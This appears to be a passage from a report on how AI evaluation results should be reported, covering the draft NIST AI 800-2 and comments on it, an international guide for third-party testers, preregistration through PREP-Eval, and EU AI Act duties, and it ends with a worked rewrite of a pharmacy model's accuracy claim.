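Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Test questions, model answers, and descriptions of how testers got around the safeguards could all help an attacker. Publishing questions also risks contaminating the training data of later models. Companies may also want to protect commercially valuable methods, but that is a much weaker reason to keep safety evidence from the public.

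In 2025, Anthropic described its private 33-question test as covering knowledge of biological weapons, which told readers too little to judge the test. Reed and colleagues point out that "knowledge" could mean recalling facts, which is easy for a model, or planning and solving problems, which would be more worrying. One example question with the dangerous parts removed would have told readers much more and carried far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

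Most of the information covered by STREAM wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. This includes the number of questions, the confidence interval, the human experts' qualifications and the date the company set its threshold. A company can therefore justify leaving out parts of its example questions and elicitation methods, but not most of the other omissions that Reed and colleagues found.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer show details that need to stay secret to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party in the model report. A developer that does this loses no marks for omitting the details.

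This is a sensible compromise, but readers have to trust the third party instead of checking the evidence. A statement that experts had "reviewed" the elicitation would be little better than the label on the invented medical exam. A useful statement would have to specify what the reviewers saw, whether they ran their own tests, what they found inadequate and whether the company could edit their conclusions.

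SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that such reviews are practical. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It published its results and methods, and says that it accepted OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation but kept control of how it ran the tests. The review also led OpenAI to fix a weakness before release.

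## Government and research standards for reporting evaluations

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on testing language models and reporting the results. The European Union legally requires some reporting, but makers of high-risk AI systems won't have to declare their systems' accuracy until December 2027 at the earliest.

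For now, companies and testers largely decide for themselves what to publish with a score. They usually leave out something that others would need to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues found such omissions in 96.5 percent of the results they audited.

### The NIST draft

The draft NIST AI 800-2 comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes it as guidance for the technical staff of developers, buyers and outside testers. The draft covers automated benchmarks, in which software marks the answers, and groups nine practices into three stages.

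In the first stage, evaluators write down what they want to measure and how someone will use the result. They then choose benchmarks and record whether each one measures the ability directly or only by proxy. A company that uses a reading comprehension test to evaluate a customer-service model would have to state that the test is a proxy.

In the second stage, evaluators design the test procedure, write the code, run it while tracking the results, and look for bugs. In the third, they analyze the results statistically, share the data, and word the conclusions.

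Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, and the published comments on the draft describe what it asks evaluators to document or report:

- the purpose of the test and the ability it is meant to measure
- what each benchmark measures, and whether it is a proxy
- the settings, such as the prompt, the scaffold, the number of attempts and whether the model had internet access
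- the score with a confidence interval or standard error
- overall results and, where possible, results for each question
- claims that go no further than what the test covered

The draft describes other practices as emerging, including releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test. It also warns that an error bar may leave out variation caused by the prompt format or the test environment. NIST's report on statistics, AI 800-3, explains how to calculate error bars for accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and on all similar questions.

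NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. Its announcement offers only the initial draft, and an international guide from July 2026 still cites that draft. NIST has meanwhile issued other drafts. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers what developers tell the public. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals, and was open for comment until 6 October.

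### What commenters wanted changed

The comment period for NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments, so the public can read only those that commenters posted themselves. AI developers may have raised objections that the public hasn't seen.

In the most detailed public comment, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents argue that the draft focuses on how often a model succeeds and neglects how reliably it behaves. They propose measuring four more properties.

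| Property | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Compare the outcomes, steps and resources used over several runs |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reword the instructions, rearrange the data, or make a tool fail |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Ask how confident it is and compare that with the results |
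| Safety | How serious are its failures? | Count how often it breaks set rules and rate the harm |

Suppose two agents each succeed 70 percent of the time on ten tasks. One always completes the same seven, while the other has a 70 percent chance of completing each task. An employer can give a person the three tasks the first agent fails, but can't do that with the second agent because it could fail on any of the ten. A single run can't distinguish the two agents, so the Princeton group runs each task five times.

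Predictability has two main parts. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination is whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right. An agent that always reports 70 percent confidence and succeeds 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

Faulty answer keys distort calibration scores especially badly. Suppose an agent reports 95 percent confidence in each of 100 answers, and 95 are right. If the key wrongly rejects ten of those, the agent's measured accuracy drops to 85 percent, which still looks good. But its calibration error rises from zero to ten points, so a perfectly calibrated agent now looks overconfident. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the Princeton group found that predictability scores improved for nearly all agents after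 tasks with known grading errors were removed.

The group tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may differ. They also say the four properties are independent of ability. This is slightly overstated, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent.

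Still, the case for repeated runs is hard to dispute, and NIST could easily require them in its guidance. Testing robustness by rewording each task costs more. Five runs of each of four wordings would mean 20 runs per task, which a small tester might not afford. The group also wants reports to state whether the model will work alone or with a person checking it, because 90 percent accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

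Eighteen civil society groups raised a different objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance applied the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers and concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, because a well-run test can miss discrimination that nobody set out to measure.

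The groups want tests in fields such as housing, lending and employment to look for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment would occur if a model suggested different neighbourhoods to two buyers whose requests differed only in the buyer's race. Disparate impact occurs when a system applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more. They also want separate results for each legally protected group, since an average can hide poor performance for a small group.

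In the alliance's own test, people who checked the raw data found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring software had missed. The alliance points out that a company may withdraw the AI model that does the grading, and nobody could then repeat the test in the same way.

In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons notes that the draft's advice on wording claims is written mainly for technical readers, although insurers already use evaluation data to price cover for companies that run AI systems. It asks NIST to explain how to turn statistics into plain summaries of risk, and how often to repeat a test. NIST should accept both suggestions, because a confidence interval does little to protect an underwriter who doesn't know what it means.

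### An international guide for outside testers

In July 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute published *Best Practice*, written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document builds on the NIST draft and is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models made by others.

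Some of the guide's advice is about elicitation, in which testers often try many prompts to find out what a model can do. If they report the score from the same questions they used to choose the prompt, it will be too high for the same reason as the score of the best of Meta's 27 variants. The guide therefore suggests using a handful of a benchmark's questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the set-up, and 20 to 30 percent for the reported score.

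This removes one bias but makes the score much less precise. On a benchmark of 198 questions, only about 40 to 60 would remain for the final test. A score of 80 percent would then have an error bar of 10 to 12 points either way, compared with less than 6 on the full set. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and testers with small benchmarks would often do better to tune their prompts on questions from another source.

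The guide also tells testers to use the exploratory questions to check that their results roughly match the developer's, in case the company hosting the model has set it up badly. But it suggests only two to five exploratory questions, which is too few for this check. A model that is right 80 percent of the time would get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time, so the check could easily raise a false alarm or miss a real fault.

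The guide has no section on reporting and explicitly leaves out how to interpret results. Its advice to report uncertainty appears only in a list of common problems during debugging. It also excludes red teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people, and it applies only partly to agents. A tester could follow every step and still publish "Model X scores 92 percent, plus or minus 2" without explaining what the number means for a buyer.

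*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), partly addresses this gap by setting out disclosure principles that apply to both automated and non-automated tests.

### Registering a plan before the test

None of these documents would necessarily reveal that a tester had run ten tests and reported only the best one. To make such selective reporting harder, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose in *PREP-Eval* that evaluators publish a plan before they collect results. Medicine adopted this practice because drug companies often hid evidence that a product didn't work or had side effects. The researchers note that AI developers have a similar incentive to report only favorable results.

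*PREP-Eval v1.0* divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluators submit their plan to a public archive that records the date. The plan describes the system, the test method, the measures of success and the planned analysis. The evaluators can change it later, but they have to document and explain every change in their final report.

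Suppose a company registers a plan to test one model on 500 questions and report the average of five runs. If it then reports only the best run, or results for only 400 of the questions, anyone can compare the report with the plan and ask why. Without the plan, readers might not know about the other runs or questions.

The date shows when the company filed the plan, but it doesn't prove that nobody had already run the test in private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way for outside researchers to avoid this problem. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. After a pilot with 14 existing models, the researchers registered their data, 11 test configurations and rules for analysis on 25 March 2026. They then ran the study on six models released after that date, so nobody on the team could have tried the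 analysis on them first.

Registering an evaluation plan can't prove that a developer hadn't already run the tests, because it has access to its own models long before release. To address this, the developer could register the plan before training ends or have an outside evaluator hold the test questions. Registration also wouldn't fix a bad test. It is most useful where a developer has many possible results to choose from, as Meta did with its chatbot variants.

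The network's guide defines preregistration in its glossary and calls it best practice, but doesn't include it in its steps. Carro and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require any evaluator it hires to follow Carro and colleagues' protocol, which would be a practical way to enforce the protocol without a new law.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their makers must declare in the instructions for use what that level is and which metric they used to measure it.

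Article 13 specifies that the instructions must give the accuracy that the maker has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. If Workado's text detector had been a high-risk system, the company would have had to warn customers that accuracy fell sharply outside academic writing.

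Neither article mentions a confidence interval or the number of test cases. A maker could arguably comply by declaring 98 percent accuracy and listing some caveats, even if it had tested only 50 cases. Technical standards may fill this gap.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

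The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate them and reduce those risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories with such models send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, the report must explain:

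- how the company ran and scored its evaluations, and how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with those of people, where relevant, and with other versions of the model
- why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would change that conclusion
- what outside evaluators found, if there were any

The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The network's guide notes that an appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to and its results hold outside the test.

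These requirements deal with the main omissions in the company reports from spring 2025, which contained no example questions and didn't explain why high scores were compatible with safety. But the full report goes to the regulator, while the public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A hospital choosing a model may therefore never see the most useful parts.

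### Which rules bind anyone

Of these texts, only the AI Act is law. A company that breaches its duties on high-risk systems, once they apply, could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The code doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, but they still have to comply with the Act in some other way. The NIST draft, the network's guide and PREP-Eval aren't binding unless a contract includes them. An American company that ignores all three can still face regulatory action for a misleading accuracy claim, as Workado did.

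The table compares what the texts ask for with the five things that NASA requires decision-makers to receive with a simulation result.

| Text | Best estimate | Uncertainty | Assessment of the evidence | Explicit warnings | Risk of relying on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Yes | Yes, as an interval or standard error | Partly: whether the benchmark is a proxy | Yes, by limiting claims to what the test covered | No |
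| Network's guide | Yes | Yes | Partly: limits of the benchmark | Partly: signs that the model recognised the test | No |
| PREP-Eval | Yes | Yes | Partly: changes to the plan and a review of the process | Partly: limitations of the evaluation | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Yes, with the metric | No explicit duty | No, not in these articles | Yes: circumstances that affect accuracy | Yes: risks to health, safety and rights |
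| EU code of practice | Yes | Partly: mainly uncertainty about how people will use the model | Yes: methods, validity and outside reports | Yes: what would undermine the case for release | Yes: why the remaining risk is acceptable |

The guides for testers call for error bars, and the AI Act calls for a description of the consequences of a wrong result, but neither calls for both. This is because NIST's readers may be testing a general-purpose model with no particular use in mind, while the maker of a hiring tool knows how employers will use it. A developer could follow NIST's guidance on statistics and the Act's requirements on warnings. The STREAM reporting standard calls for both uncertainty and an explanation of the developer's conclusion, but it covers only tests of chemical and biological risk.

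### Rewriting a 92 percent claim

Suppose a developer advertises a tool for hospital pharmacists with the sentence "Model X scores 92 percent and is expert-validated". A version that covers all five items might read as follows (all figures are invented).

> Model X, version 2.1, correctly answered 92 percent of 500 multiple-choice questions about drug interactions, averaged over five runs (95 percent confidence interval: 90 to 94). It scored 95 percent on the 400 questions about adults but 80 percent on the 100 about children (interval: 73 to 87). It was right in all five runs on 430 questions, wrong in all five on 20, and inconsistent on 50. Before the test, two hospital pharmacists checked the answer key and removed 31 faulty questions. They did not assess the model's answers, and nobody has tested the model with pharmacists at work. The developer registered its plan on 2 March, ran the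 test a week later with one fixed prompt and no internet access, and followed the plan without changes. The result does not cover free-text questions, languages other than English or later versions of the model. In 30 of its 200 wrong answers across the five runs, the model described a dangerous combination as safe. A hospital that relied on it without a pharmacist's check could harm patients, so the result supports a supervised trial but not unsupervised use.

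The first sentence names the task and version, so a reader knows what the 92 percent refers to. It also gives an interval, which NIST asks for.

The separate scores for adults and children follow the fair housing groups' advice and Article 13. The original average was correct, but a children's hospital should expect a score closer to 80 percent.

The repeated-run results come from the Princeton proposal. The developer can study the 20 questions the model always gets wrong and perhaps find a common cause. A pharmacist who twice asks one of the 50 questions the model answers inconsistently might get two different answers.

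A description of what two people did has replaced "expert-validated". Readers of the original could easily have thought that experts had approved the model's answers, when they had checked only the questions. The date of their check also matters, because if they had removed questions after the test, they might have been tempted to drop the ones the model got wrong.

The registration date comes from PREP-Eval and lets readers compare the result with the plan. The summary includes the prompt and internet access because either could change the score. A full report would list the remaining settings, but a buyer doesn't need all of them in a summary.

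The last four sentences give the warnings and the risk. Dangerous errors make up only 1.2 percent of the model's 2,500 answers, and the original score counted them the same as harmless mistakes. A hospital needs this information most, even though a marketing department would most like to cut it.

The new version is far longer than the original sentence, and many buyers won't read it all. The Box Commons asks for plain summaries, so a shorter version could go at the top of the page: "Model X correctly answered about nine in ten test questions on drug interactions, but only eight in ten of those about children. It sometimes called dangerous combinations safe, so a pharmacist must check every answer."
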